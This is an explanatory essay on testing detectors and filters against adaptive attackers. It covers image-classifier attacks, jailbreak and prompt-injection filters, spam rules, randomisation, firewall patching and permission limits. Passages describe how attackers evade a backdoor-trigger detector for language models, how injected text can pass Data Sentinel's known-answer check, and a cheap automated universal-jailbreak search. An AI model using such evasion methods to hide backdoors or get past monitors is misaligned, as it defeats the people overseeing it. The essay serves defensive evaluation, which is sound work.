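An input that gets past a detector may no longer be an attack. In one task in *Adaptive Adversaries*, the attacker had to persuade a code reviewer to approve a program with a security flaw. Attackers that could see their earlier attempts had 13 wins, but in two of these the attacker had sent a program with the flaw fixed, and the reviewer had approved it. The automatic check looked only for the word "approved", so it counted both as successes.

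Checks can also miss real successes. The benchmark's main check found 108 successful attacks in 945 contests. A broader check, which searched the whole answer for protected text, found 152, but in some of the extra cases the defender had only repeated text that the attacker supplied. Testers need to read a sample of both the successes and the failures, and to state which check produced the published figure.

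### Attacking the parts and then the whole

One of the thirteen defenses Tramèr and colleagues studied was a detector that adds random noise to a picture and compares the classifier's scores with and without the noise. Its designers expected noise to change the scores much more for altered pictures than for natural ones. They reported a detection rate of 71.4%. They had also tried an adaptive attack that made altered pictures less sensitive to noise, but it rarely worked.

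Tramèr and colleagues found the reason by splitting the detector's score into two parts. One rises if noise often changes the label, and the other rises if the classifier is unusually confident. Standard attacks raise one part or the other. Attacks that change a picture as little as possible stop just past the border between two labels, where a little noise can push the picture back. Attacks that push the picture as far past the border as possible make the classifier abnormally confident. The designers' adaptive attack addressed only the part of the score that measures the effect of noise.

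The new attack picked an ordinary picture with a different label, then altered the target picture until the classifier gave both nearly the same scores. The detector caught only 17% of these attacks. A more elaborate version of the detector, which used ten kinds of noise and needed thousands of noisy copies of each picture, caught only 10%. It presumably did worse because, with more checks, each one had to be less strict to keep the false alarm rate the same. When the attack also took the noise into account, the detection rate fell to zero, below the false alarm rate on natural pictures.

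Testers also have to combine their attacks on the parts to match how the detector makes its decision. Another of the thirteen defenses had a separate detector for each label, but used only the one for the label the classifier chose. Its designers wasted effort in their attack on the other detectors. By targeting only the relevant one, Tramèr and colleagues cut the system's accuracy on attacked pictures from 30% to 11% at a 5% false alarm rate.

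This step is easier for a hand-weighted detector. Testers can find the easiest edit that suppresses each signal and keeps the attack working, then calculate which combination evades the detector with the least total effort, as in the knapsack problem. They still have to build the complete attack, because an edit that suppresses one signal may set off another. Arunkumar and colleagues could similarly calculate the strongest undetected attack on their monitor without a search, because the monitor accepts all estimates within a single range and no others. An attacker who knew the thresholds could still succeed on 4.6% of readings from healthy machines, compared with 52.9% before.

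Examining each signal separately can also show whether the signals failed or the rule that combines them did. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, developed a detector for language models that someone has secretly trained to misbehave when a trigger phrase appears. It scores every word or word fragment at several places in the model's weights and reports the one with the highest score anywhere. Khilar wrote the rule down before testing it, and it then found part of the trigger in 14 of 14 ordinary cases. When an attacker trained the model to keep this score low, the detector found part of the trigger in none of eight cases, and the trigger worked as well as before. In all eight models, part of the trigger still ranked first in at least one place, but taking the maximum hid it because something else scored higher elsewhere.

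### When to stop searching

Another of the thirteen defenses combined several classifiers trained to make different mistakes. Its designers reported that it labelled 48% of attacked pictures correctly. They had used several attacks, but three of these were nearly the same, and each took only ten steps. Tramèr and colleagues strengthened the attack gradually:

| Change to the attack | Accuracy on attacked pictures |
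|---|---|
| None | 48% |
| Larger steps | 26% |
| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| Three attempts per picture | 7% |
| A different kind of attack on the remaining pictures | 5% |
| Several attempts with the different attack | 0% |

Running the attack for more than 250 steps made no difference. A tester who stopped there would have reported an accuracy of 10%, although the true figure was zero. When success levels off, it shows only that one method has reached its limit. Carlini and colleagues suggest doubling the number of steps to see whether success still rises, then using methods that work in different ways. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, success was still rising at the 15-round limit, so more rounds would probably have produced higher success rates.

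Raising the budget also helps testers find mistakes in their own attacks. With no limit on the changes, an attack should always succeed, because the attacker could replace the whole input. One of the thirteen defenses protected a speech recogniser, and the defense's designers reported that even an unlimited attack sometimes failed. Tramèr and colleagues took this as a sign of an error. Their version of the attack always succeeded, with a typical distortion of 46 units, compared with 41 against the unprotected recogniser.

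If a detector makes random choices, the budget should include repeated tries with the same input. One randomised classifier mislabelled 5% to 10% of unaltered pictures, so an attacker could resubmit the same picture until the classifier got it wrong.

### Human testers and published code

Tramèr and colleagues argue that no automatic tool can replace a person who studies the particular defense. AutoAttack, a leading tool of the time, had been run on four of the defenses they attacked, and on two of those it succeeded only partly while they succeeded completely. Automatic tools have improved since, but the human contestants in the study by Nasr and colleagues still did better than the automated search. One reason, according to Jain, Hartmann and Li, is that language models refuse to write some attacks that a person would try.

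Using a variety of attackers helps even when the attackers are programs. In the benchmark, three models produced 1.7 to 2.2 times as many distinct successful inputs as the best single model did, although this took three times as many contests.

A human-written attack becomes part of a static test when someone reuses it on another system. *Breaking Agent Backbones* (2025) built a benchmark from 194,331 attacks collected from the public and ran it on more than 30 models. These attacks cover far more ideas than a small team could think of, but the people who wrote them could not adjust them to each new model.

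Published code lets other people find errors that the designers missed. One of the thirteen defenses was a detector that counted how many steps it took to change a picture's label. Its designers tested it with two versions of an attack that normally give similar results, but one succeeded 8.5% of the time and the other more than 32%. The gap made Tramèr and colleagues suspicious, and they found in the published code that the attack left out a standard operation that keeps its steps the same size. The detector used the same faulty routine to count steps, so the error probably weakened both the test and the defense.

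Without a defense's code, outsiders have to rebuild it before they can test it. Carlini and colleagues describe an earlier review in which rebuilding the defenses took five times as long as testing them. If a detector is already in use, its operator should hear about an attack before the public does. Tramèr and colleagues contacted the designers of all thirteen defenses they tested before publishing, and the designers of twelve confirmed the results.

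### What zero successes prove

Suppose that none of n attacks succeeds. If each attack has the same probability p of success and the attempts are independent, the probability of seeing no successes is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p that would make this result only 5% likely:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

For 300 attempts, this gives the earlier limit of about 1%. At that rate, a patient attacker would probably still succeed within a few hundred tries.

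The attempts are rarely independent. If a detector has a rule for a certain phrase, 300 messages containing that phrase test little more than that rule. Similarly, the 3,000 records in the study by Pratap and colleagues repeated the same 100 prompts.

The limit also applies only to the kind of attack tested. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, attackers that couldn't see their earlier attempts won none of 36 contests. The formula gives an upper limit of about 8% on their win rate, and the slightly different method that Jain, Hartmann and Li used gives 9.6%. On the same tasks, attackers that could see their earlier attempts won 36% of the time.

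A larger random test doesn't solve this problem. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a billion random cases. A million random tests would have only about a 0.1% chance of revealing the failure, but an attacker would deliberately search for it.

### Are the attackers too strong?

Carlini and colleagues tell testers to assume an "infinitely thorough" attacker, who will spend as long as it takes to find the best attack. Real attackers have limited time, and many would gain little from success. In the same guide, Carlini and colleagues doubt that anyone has much financial motive to make self-driving cars misread road signs. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, point out that attackers in language-model research can usually write any input, which makes them much stronger than attackers who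 can change a picture only slightly. They also report the view that a defense may be good enough if it makes successful attacks unlikely.

Even a thorough attacker has to stay within the stated limits on what they know and what they can change. Within those limits, a low cap on effort is hard to justify. Carlini and colleagues note that hardly any realistic attacker could run 100 steps of a search but not 1,000. One skilled person may also be enough to find an attack that others can then copy.

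The best answer to the objection is to report how often attacks succeed at each budget, and to state the budget in money, tries and working time. UK AISI's search for a universal jailbreak cost about $330, but developing the method took months. Readers can then judge which budgets matter to them. A spammer who earns a fraction of a cent per message will give up early, while someone who wants instructions for a weapon may need only one success.

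### Are the results comparable?

Rando and colleagues also warn that results for language models are hard to reproduce and compare. Companies change their models without saying so, so last month's results may describe a system that no longer exists. Automatic judges may count any answer that isn't a refusal as harmful, or an attack may fool the judge as well as the defense. A defense that used the judge itself as its filter would get a perfect score by blocking everything the judge labeled harmful.

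Another problem is that an adaptive test reveals only the best attack the testers found, and a good attack is different for each defense. If 40% of attacks get past one filter and 60% get past another, the first filter may be stronger, or its testers may have given up sooner.

Testers can reduce these problems by recording the exact version of the system and saving every exchange. Carlini and colleagues also recommend combining the results of different attacks input by input, because separate averages don't show how much the attacks overlap. If two attacks each succeed on 40 of 100 inputs, the defense fails on 40% of inputs if both succeed on the same 40, and on 80% if they succeed on entirely different ones. Rando and colleagues suggest measuring progress on narrow, well-defined problems, and treating attacks on real products as evidence of a danger, even when nobody can measure it precisely.

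Hand-weighted detectors avoid some of these difficulties because a given version of the rules always gives the same input the same score. Floris and colleagues could run one attack program against the same firewall rules under several sets of weights, so differences in the testers' skill did not affect the comparison.

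## Ways to slow adaptation, and uses that fixed rules still have

Capping the weights, retraining them, and banning accounts that probe the detector can all make evasion harder. But the detector stays the same between changes, and an attacker can study it during that time. Randomizing the weights means the attacker no longer has a fixed detector to study.

### Choosing the weights at random

Suppose the invented chatbot filter has two sets of weights and picks one at random for each message. As before, the attacker loses 4 by evading the original weights of 4, 3, 3 and 2, and 7 by evading the weights of 1, 6, 3 and 2, which force the attacker to give up the forbidden request (B). An attacker who doesn't know which set will apply can accept a loss of 4 for an even chance of passing, or a loss of 8 to pass under both sets by keeping only A.

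If a successful attack is worth 6, neither option is profitable. Spending 4 brings in 3 on average, and spending 8 brings in 6. An attacker who knew that the original weights applied would have spent 4 and made a profit of 2.

Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2008), in *Adversarial Pattern Classification Using Multiple Classifiers and Randomisation*, used Dalvi and colleagues' model of a spammer to show that this kind of uncertainty pushes attackers into choices that are too cautious or too risky. They tested this on SpamAssassin's 619 rules by fitting 100 sets of weights, each to a different random sample of 1,000 emails, and assuming that the filter was equally likely to use any set. The simulated spammer's payoff rose by 5 for each message that got through and fell by 1 for each point removed.

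| What the spammer did | Spam missed |
|---|---|
| Sent messages unchanged | 0.97% |
| Adapted, knowing which weights applied | 19.55% |
| Adapted, knowing all 100 sets but not which one applied | 11.21% |

Hiding which set was chosen cut the misses by more than 40%, even though the spammer knew every set. As in the same researchers' later tests, the experiment simulated the spammer's changes by altering scores, without rewriting any email. The simulated spammer also made only one decision per message and never tried again.

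An attacker who can retry is much more likely to succeed. In the chatbot example, the message that costs 4 to prepare passes half the time, so sending it five times gives a 97% chance that at least one copy gets through. A filter that always used the second set of weights would have blocked all five. When attempts are nearly free, mixing strong and weak weights can therefore be worse than always using the strong ones.

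### When random choice helps

Vorobeychik and Li (2014), in *Optimal Randomized Classification in Adversarial Settings*, worked out how a defender should choose between two classifiers. Let Δ be the share of inputs on which the two disagree. The attacker finds an input that fools one of them, and the defender uses that one half the time. The other half of the time, the input also fools the second classifier with probability 1 − Δ. The attack therefore succeeds with probability

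½ + ½(1 − Δ) = 1 − Δ/2

Two accurate classifiers can't disagree often. If each is wrong on 5% of inputs, they disagree on at most 10%, and the attack still succeeds at least 95% of the time. Vorobeychik and Li saw this in an experiment with email, where choosing randomly between classifiers made the filter harder to copy, but the advantage faded as the classifiers learned from more data and became more alike. Their formula may understate the benefit of random choice, because it assumes that the classifiers disagree as rarely on an attacker's chosen input as on ordinary ones. It may also overstate the benefit, since an attacker who finds an input that fools both classifiers will always succeed.

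The best policy depends on the attacker. Against a targeted attack, in which the attacker tries to get a particular input through, the defender should use each classifier half the time, even if one is less accurate. Against an indiscriminate attack, which affects a broad range of inputs, the defender should usually use only the more accurate one. Vorobeychik and Li consider spam closer to an indiscriminate attack and phishing aimed at a chosen person closer to a targeted one.

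Later work randomised other parts of the detector. *Randomized Operating Point Selection in Adversarial Classification* (Lisý, 2014) found that varying the threshold of a network intrusion detector forced a rational attacker to use less efficient attacks. *Randomized Prediction Games for Adversarial Machine Learning* (Rota Bulò, Biggio and colleagues, 2016) randomised both the attacker's and the classifier's strategies. On spam and malicious PDF files, this method gave a better balance between detection and false alarms than earlier secure classifiers, including against attacks it was not designed for.

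### Averaging away the randomness

If a detector adds random noise to its score, an attacker who can repeat a query can average the answers. Averaging M answers divides the typical error by √M, so 100 repeats reduce it to a tenth. If the detector returns only a verdict, the attacker can count how often a message passes.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) used this principle against image classifiers that randomly alter each picture before labelling it. The attack optimises the average result over many random alterations, so it finds changes to the picture that work despite most of them. In *On the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), averaging over ten samples removed the whole benefit of random alterations.

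Those attackers could calculate gradients. For attackers who can only send queries, averaging takes more queries. *Understanding the Robustness of Randomized Feature Defense Against Query-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2023) found that sending each query five or ten times weakened a randomised image classifier but left it with some advantage. *Fooling the Textual Fooler via Randomizing Latent Representations* (2023) reports that averaging made attacks on a text classifier less successful under the usual query limit, because attackers ran out of queries before finding a text that worked. Averaging helped the attacker when the limit was ten times higher.

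Random choice can therefore slow an attacker if the defender also limits queries or notices repeated ones. The defender can also make the random choice once for each input, so that repeating a query gives the same result. *ADS-C* (2026) does this to protect a classifier from being copied, although it means that some inputs will always get a wrong answer. With a spam filter, an attacker might get a new random choice by changing one unimportant word. Keeping the same weights for an entire account or day would prevent that, but would also give the attacker longer to study them.

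Randomness also causes problems for honest users. If the same message passes in the morning and bounces in the afternoon, its sender can't tell what went wrong, and the administrator has to look up which weights applied before explaining the decision.

### Updating faster than attackers adapt

Operators can also change the rules whenever someone finds a way around them. How well this works depends on two times: the hours E that attackers need to find a new bypass after each update, and the hours R that the defender needs to notice it and deploy a fix. If the two sides keep taking turns, the share of time in which a working bypass exists is

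R/(E + R)

If attackers need two days to find a bypass and the defender needs half an hour to fix it, a working bypass is available about 1% of the time. If attackers need only two hours, that rises to 20%. If the defender also takes a day to notice each bypass, it rises to 92%.

Two serious software flaws show what these times can look like. The first, called Log4Shell, was in a widely used program library that keeps logs. Graham-Cumming and Martinho, in *Exploitation of Log4j CVE-2021-44228 before public disclosure*, describe what Cloudflare's firewall saw in December 2021. The first attack after disclosure arrived within nine minutes. At first, attackers used plain versions that simple rules could match, and disguised ones were fairly rare for a couple of days. Then they became common, with some disguises tailored to the library itself. (Cloudflare also found three attempts from eight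 days before the disclosure, when nobody could have written a rule for a flaw they didn't know about.)

The second flaw, React2Shell, allowed attackers to run their own code on many websites. According to *React2Shell (CVE-2025-55182)* (2025), a working public exploit began to circulate about 30 hours after the disclosure on December 3, 2025. The hosting company Vercel offered $50,000 for each new technique that got past its firewall, and the 116 participants found 20, according to its *Our $1 million hacker challenge for React2Shell*. Vercel shipped 20 updates in the first 48 hours, and its average response time fell from two hours to 30 minutes per finding. It turned every confirmed report into an automatic test so that later rule changes would not reopen the same hole.

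The 30 minutes do not include the time it takes to notice a bypass, because researchers reported each one to collect the reward, whereas a criminal would have kept quiet. Vercel spent $1 million to get those reports, which is hard to justify for an ordinary weakness in a typical filter. Most of the reports came in the first day, but the later ones were more sophisticated, so fewer reports did not mean that only easy bypasses remained.

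Automatic updates face the same limit. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) describes a jailbreak detector that searches the web for new attacks and adds them to its knowledge. In tests with ten representative kinds of jailbreak, the detector caught 93% of harmful queries at the input stage. Its searches could shorten the time between an attack's publication and a defense against it, but they can't find unpublished attacks.

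Writing rules quickly also makes mistakes more likely. SiliconANGLE reports that Cloudflare uses AI to help draft temporary firewall rules for newly found flaws. Each rule applies only to the kind of request that could reach the vulnerable code. A person must approve it before it takes effect, which takes time but reduces the risk that a careless rule will block a website's customers.

### Signals that are hard to change separately

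Evasion would be harder if suppressing one signal always disturbed another. A study of quantum computers by Sipani (2026), in *Trinetra.Q*, gives a clear example.

Qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer, are prone to frequent errors. Error correction spreads one unit of information over several qubits and repeatedly runs a set of checks on them. A program called a decoder uses the pattern of failed checks to work out which errors to correct. An attacker who tampers with this pattern could make the decoder introduce errors instead.

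One of Trinetra.Q's five detectors tracks how often each check fails, how many fail per run on average, and how often two consecutive runs give the same pattern. It learns the normal values, then raises an alarm if any of them moves too far, for example by three standard errors. A normal value on one statistic can't offset an abnormal value on another, as it could in a weighted sum.

Sipani tested the detector on data from three IBM quantum computers, with tampering added to the recorded results. It detected all four kinds of tampering. Sipani then assumed an attacker who knew exactly how the detector worked, and tried 60 policies that changed check results in different places, at different rates and in different combinations. None of them made the computer's results worse while keeping every monitored statistic normal. An attacker who made one check fail more often could hide the change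 in the total by making another fail less often, but that check's own failure rate then revealed the attack.

The result is encouraging, but 60 policies are a small search. Even if they were a random sample of all possible attacks, zero successes would be compatible with a success rate of up to about 5%. The policies were also similar, since all of them flipped individual check results. In principle, an attacker could instead feed the decoder genuine patterns from other runs. The averages would stay the same, and the decoder would correct the wrong errors. Sipani acknowledges that the analysis covers only the attacks it models.

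Another detector looks for runs in which the decoder was almost undecided between two corrections, because an attacker could exploit them. Only 1.7% of the inputs that cause harmful errors avoid producing such a near-tie, which Sipani treats as a strict limit on an adaptive attacker. But an attacker who can find those inputs can use only them. In simulations, the detector also missed an ordinary attack that affected 2% of runs, though it caught one that affected 5%.

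### How far this carries over to text and code

The quantum detector has three advantages over a text filter. A quantum computer runs the same calculation thousands of times, so small changes in an average stand out. The normal values are stable enough to measure in advance. The attacker also has to tamper with the data that the detector measures, because those data determine the corrections.

An attacker needs to send a harmful request only once, and can word it in many ways without changing its purpose. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) notes that rules are fast and precise on known attack wording, but that paraphrases and synonyms get past them. Trained classifiers handle paraphrases better, but they more often flag legitimate questions about attacks.

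Code is a more promising case, because a program has to act to do harm. A program that steals passwords must read them and send them somewhere, and PRETEXT's attacker found that combination the hardest to hide. So a signal that tracks data from a password file to the network is closer to the quantum checks than one that matches a suspicious phrase. But some legitimate programs also read passwords and use the network, and Wagner and Soto's attacker found another way to reach the same goal when the first was too visible.

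Trinetra.Q also hides test calculations with known answers among a user's real ones. If malware in the control system changes results slightly, it changes the test results too, and the small differences add up over many runs. Detection held until the simulated attacker could recognise about 90% of the test calculations, and failed as that share approached 99%. Data Sentinel uses a similar idea for prompt injection. It asks a model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the text under inspection. But the attackers studied by Nasr and colleagues could write text that didn't disrupt this test and still changed the real task, so a known-answer test works only if an attack can't treat the test differently from the real task.

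### Limiting what an undetected attack can do

A permission controls whether a program may take a certain action, whoever asked for it, so enforcing it doesn't depend on a detector recognizing an attack. If an email assistant can read messages but has no means of sending them, a hidden instruction to forward the inbox will fail however innocent it looks.

The same reasoning applies to a sandbox, an isolated environment in which a program can reach only certain files and services. Neither control needs to recognise the attack, so rewording doesn't help the attacker. A simple formula shows why this matters when attackers adapt:

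expected loss per attack = miss rate × damage if missed

Suppose a customer-service agent can read 1,000 customers' records and its filter misses 10% of attacks. The average attack exposes up to 100 records. If attackers adapt and the miss rate rises to 90%, that average rises to as many as 900. But if the agent can read only the record of the customer it is serving, the average stays below one record, even when the filter misses 90% of attacks.

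Vercel added such a limit against React2Shell. The attack relied on a JavaScript feature that turns text into running code, which websites did not need at that point. Vercel blocked the feature while pages were being built, after confirming on real traffic that nothing legitimate depended on it. The block covered 96% of Vercel's traffic and worked whether or not the firewall had detected the attack. It also triggered an alert each time it stopped an attempt, so Vercel could see when an attack had got past its firewall, a direct measure of misses that few operators of detectors have. On this basis Vercel calls its firewall highly effective, though it gives no figure for the attacks that got through.

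*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews reported real-world attacks on machine learning and proposes changes to the surrounding systems that could have reduced the risk without a more robust model. Cloudflare likewise argues in *Defend against frontier cyber models* (2026) that the design of the system around a flaw matters more than how fast someone repairs it. Cloudflare sells products for this purpose, but Vercel's experience supports the point.

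These controls have drawbacks too. Vercel could block a feature that nobody needed, but an office assistant may have to send emails and delete files, and an attacker can misuse any ability the assistant needs. The operator can require a person to confirm such actions, though people who see many harmless requests may start approving them without reading. Someone also has to write the permissions and keep them up to date. Enforcement can also have flaws, and attackers look for them, as the escape code in Wagner and Soto's exploit shows, but rewording an attack won't help find them.

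### How real attackers behave

The adaptive attacks in research papers may be a poor guide to the attacks most filters face. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) searched a public database of AI incidents and found no real attack that used gradients, the calculations behind the strongest attacks on image classifiers.

The researchers then examined a security company's deep-learning detector of phishing websites. In July 2022 alone, it was uncertain about roughly 9,000 pages, which people had to classify. Most of these pages were unlike anything in its training data. In a small sample of the rest, the researchers found simple tricks that phishers had used for decades.

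In a 2021 anti-phishing contest, participants had to get past a detector with as few queries as possible. The winning team needed 320 and the third-placed team 608, and both relied on their knowledge of phishing instead of an attack algorithm. The third-placed team submitted first and the winners last, so counting queries alone would miss the value of the attackers' time. Only three of 88 research papers on attacks against machine learning gave any cost in money.

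Apruzzese and colleagues conclude that a defense is still worth having even if it stops only attackers with limited knowledge, because such attackers are more common. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) reaches the same conclusion for network intrusion detection, where outsiders normally can't query the detector.

This evidence doesn't show that real attackers ignore the detector. A phisher who distorts a company's logo to confuse a scanner has adapted to it without calculating anything, and tricks like that defeat fixed rules. The 9,000 pages were also ones the detector was uncertain about, so a page that fooled it completely would have been confidently classified as harmless and left out of the sample. Apruzzese and colleagues say that attackers may be using gradients without anyone being able to prove it.

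In *A Closer Look At Modern Evasive Phishing Emails*, Boulila, Dacier and colleagues studied attacks that such a sample leaves out. Over ten months, they analysed phishing emails that passed every layer of security at five companies and were then reported by recipients. They say that sophisticated evasion is becoming more common. Their collection includes only messages that got through, so it can't show what share of all phishing is this sophisticated. It also leaves out messages that recipients didn't report because they were fooled.

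### Rules as a first filter

Both findings can be true if many crude attacks accompany a smaller number of careful ones. Log4Shell followed this pattern. Plain attacks remained popular even after disguised ones became common, and a simple rule could still block the plain ones. Vercel's firewall blocked more than six million attempts to exploit React2Shell in a few weeks, 2.3 million of them in one day.

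Fixed rules suit this kind of traffic because, as *SoK* (2025), a review of jailbreak filters, points out, they take little compute to run and are easy to interpret. Nasr and colleagues got past even combinations of detectors but still consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attackers.

Running the rules before a language-model check saves more money when attacks are common. Suppose the language-model check costs a tenth of a cent per request and the rules cost almost nothing. If a million requests include 1,000 attacks and the rules block 600 of them, the operator saves 60 cents out of $1,000. On a day with 2.3 million crude attacks, the rules could save up to $2,300, and the slower language-model check would be less likely to become overloaded.

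It is safer to use the rules only to block requests early, never to declare them harmless. The operator could save far more by letting every request that passes the rules skip the language model, but an attacker would then have to beat only the rules. Facebook's spam detector, as Apruzzese and colleagues describe it, has four layers. The first ones stop bulk attacks, and only a few events reach the last one, where deep learning is most useful. The system also delays its response, so spammers may not learn which action exposed them.

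### When AI makes adaptation cheaper

The economic case for fixed rules assumes that many attackers won't bother to get around them. An attacker will bother if

N × v > C

where N is the number of otherwise blocked attempts that the evasion would get through, v is what each is worth, and C is the cost of finding the evasion. Suppose a spammer could get 50,000 more messages through, each worth one cent. The evasion is then worth $500. If it takes an expert $2,000 worth of time, the spammer will keep sending the old messages, and the old rule will keep catching them. At $330, which is what UK AISI's automated search for a universal jailbreak cost to run, the spammer would pay.

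That search attacked a much stronger filter than most spammers face. Developing such a program takes months, but once it exists, other attackers pay only to run it. PRETEXT also needs no expert for each new attack, because a language model does the rewriting. Both results come from researchers, so they show what adaptation can cost but not how often criminals do it. Security MEA's *Cloudflare Highlights Emerging Risks and Realities of Frontier AI Models* quotes Cloudflare as saying that attackers are already getting faster.

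A fall in C matters most for widely used rules, because one evasion works against many targets and N is large. A private rule on a small website protects less, but attackers have less reason to study it. Cheap automation also weakens that protection, since a program can study thousands of small targets in turn.

AI also reduces defenders' work. Vercel found that models were good at working out the subtle conditions in researchers' reports and turning them into tests. But defenders have more to lose from a mistake. A failed attack usually wastes a few cents and a little of the attacker's time, while a bad firewall rule can block paying customers, so Cloudflare has a person approve each rule.
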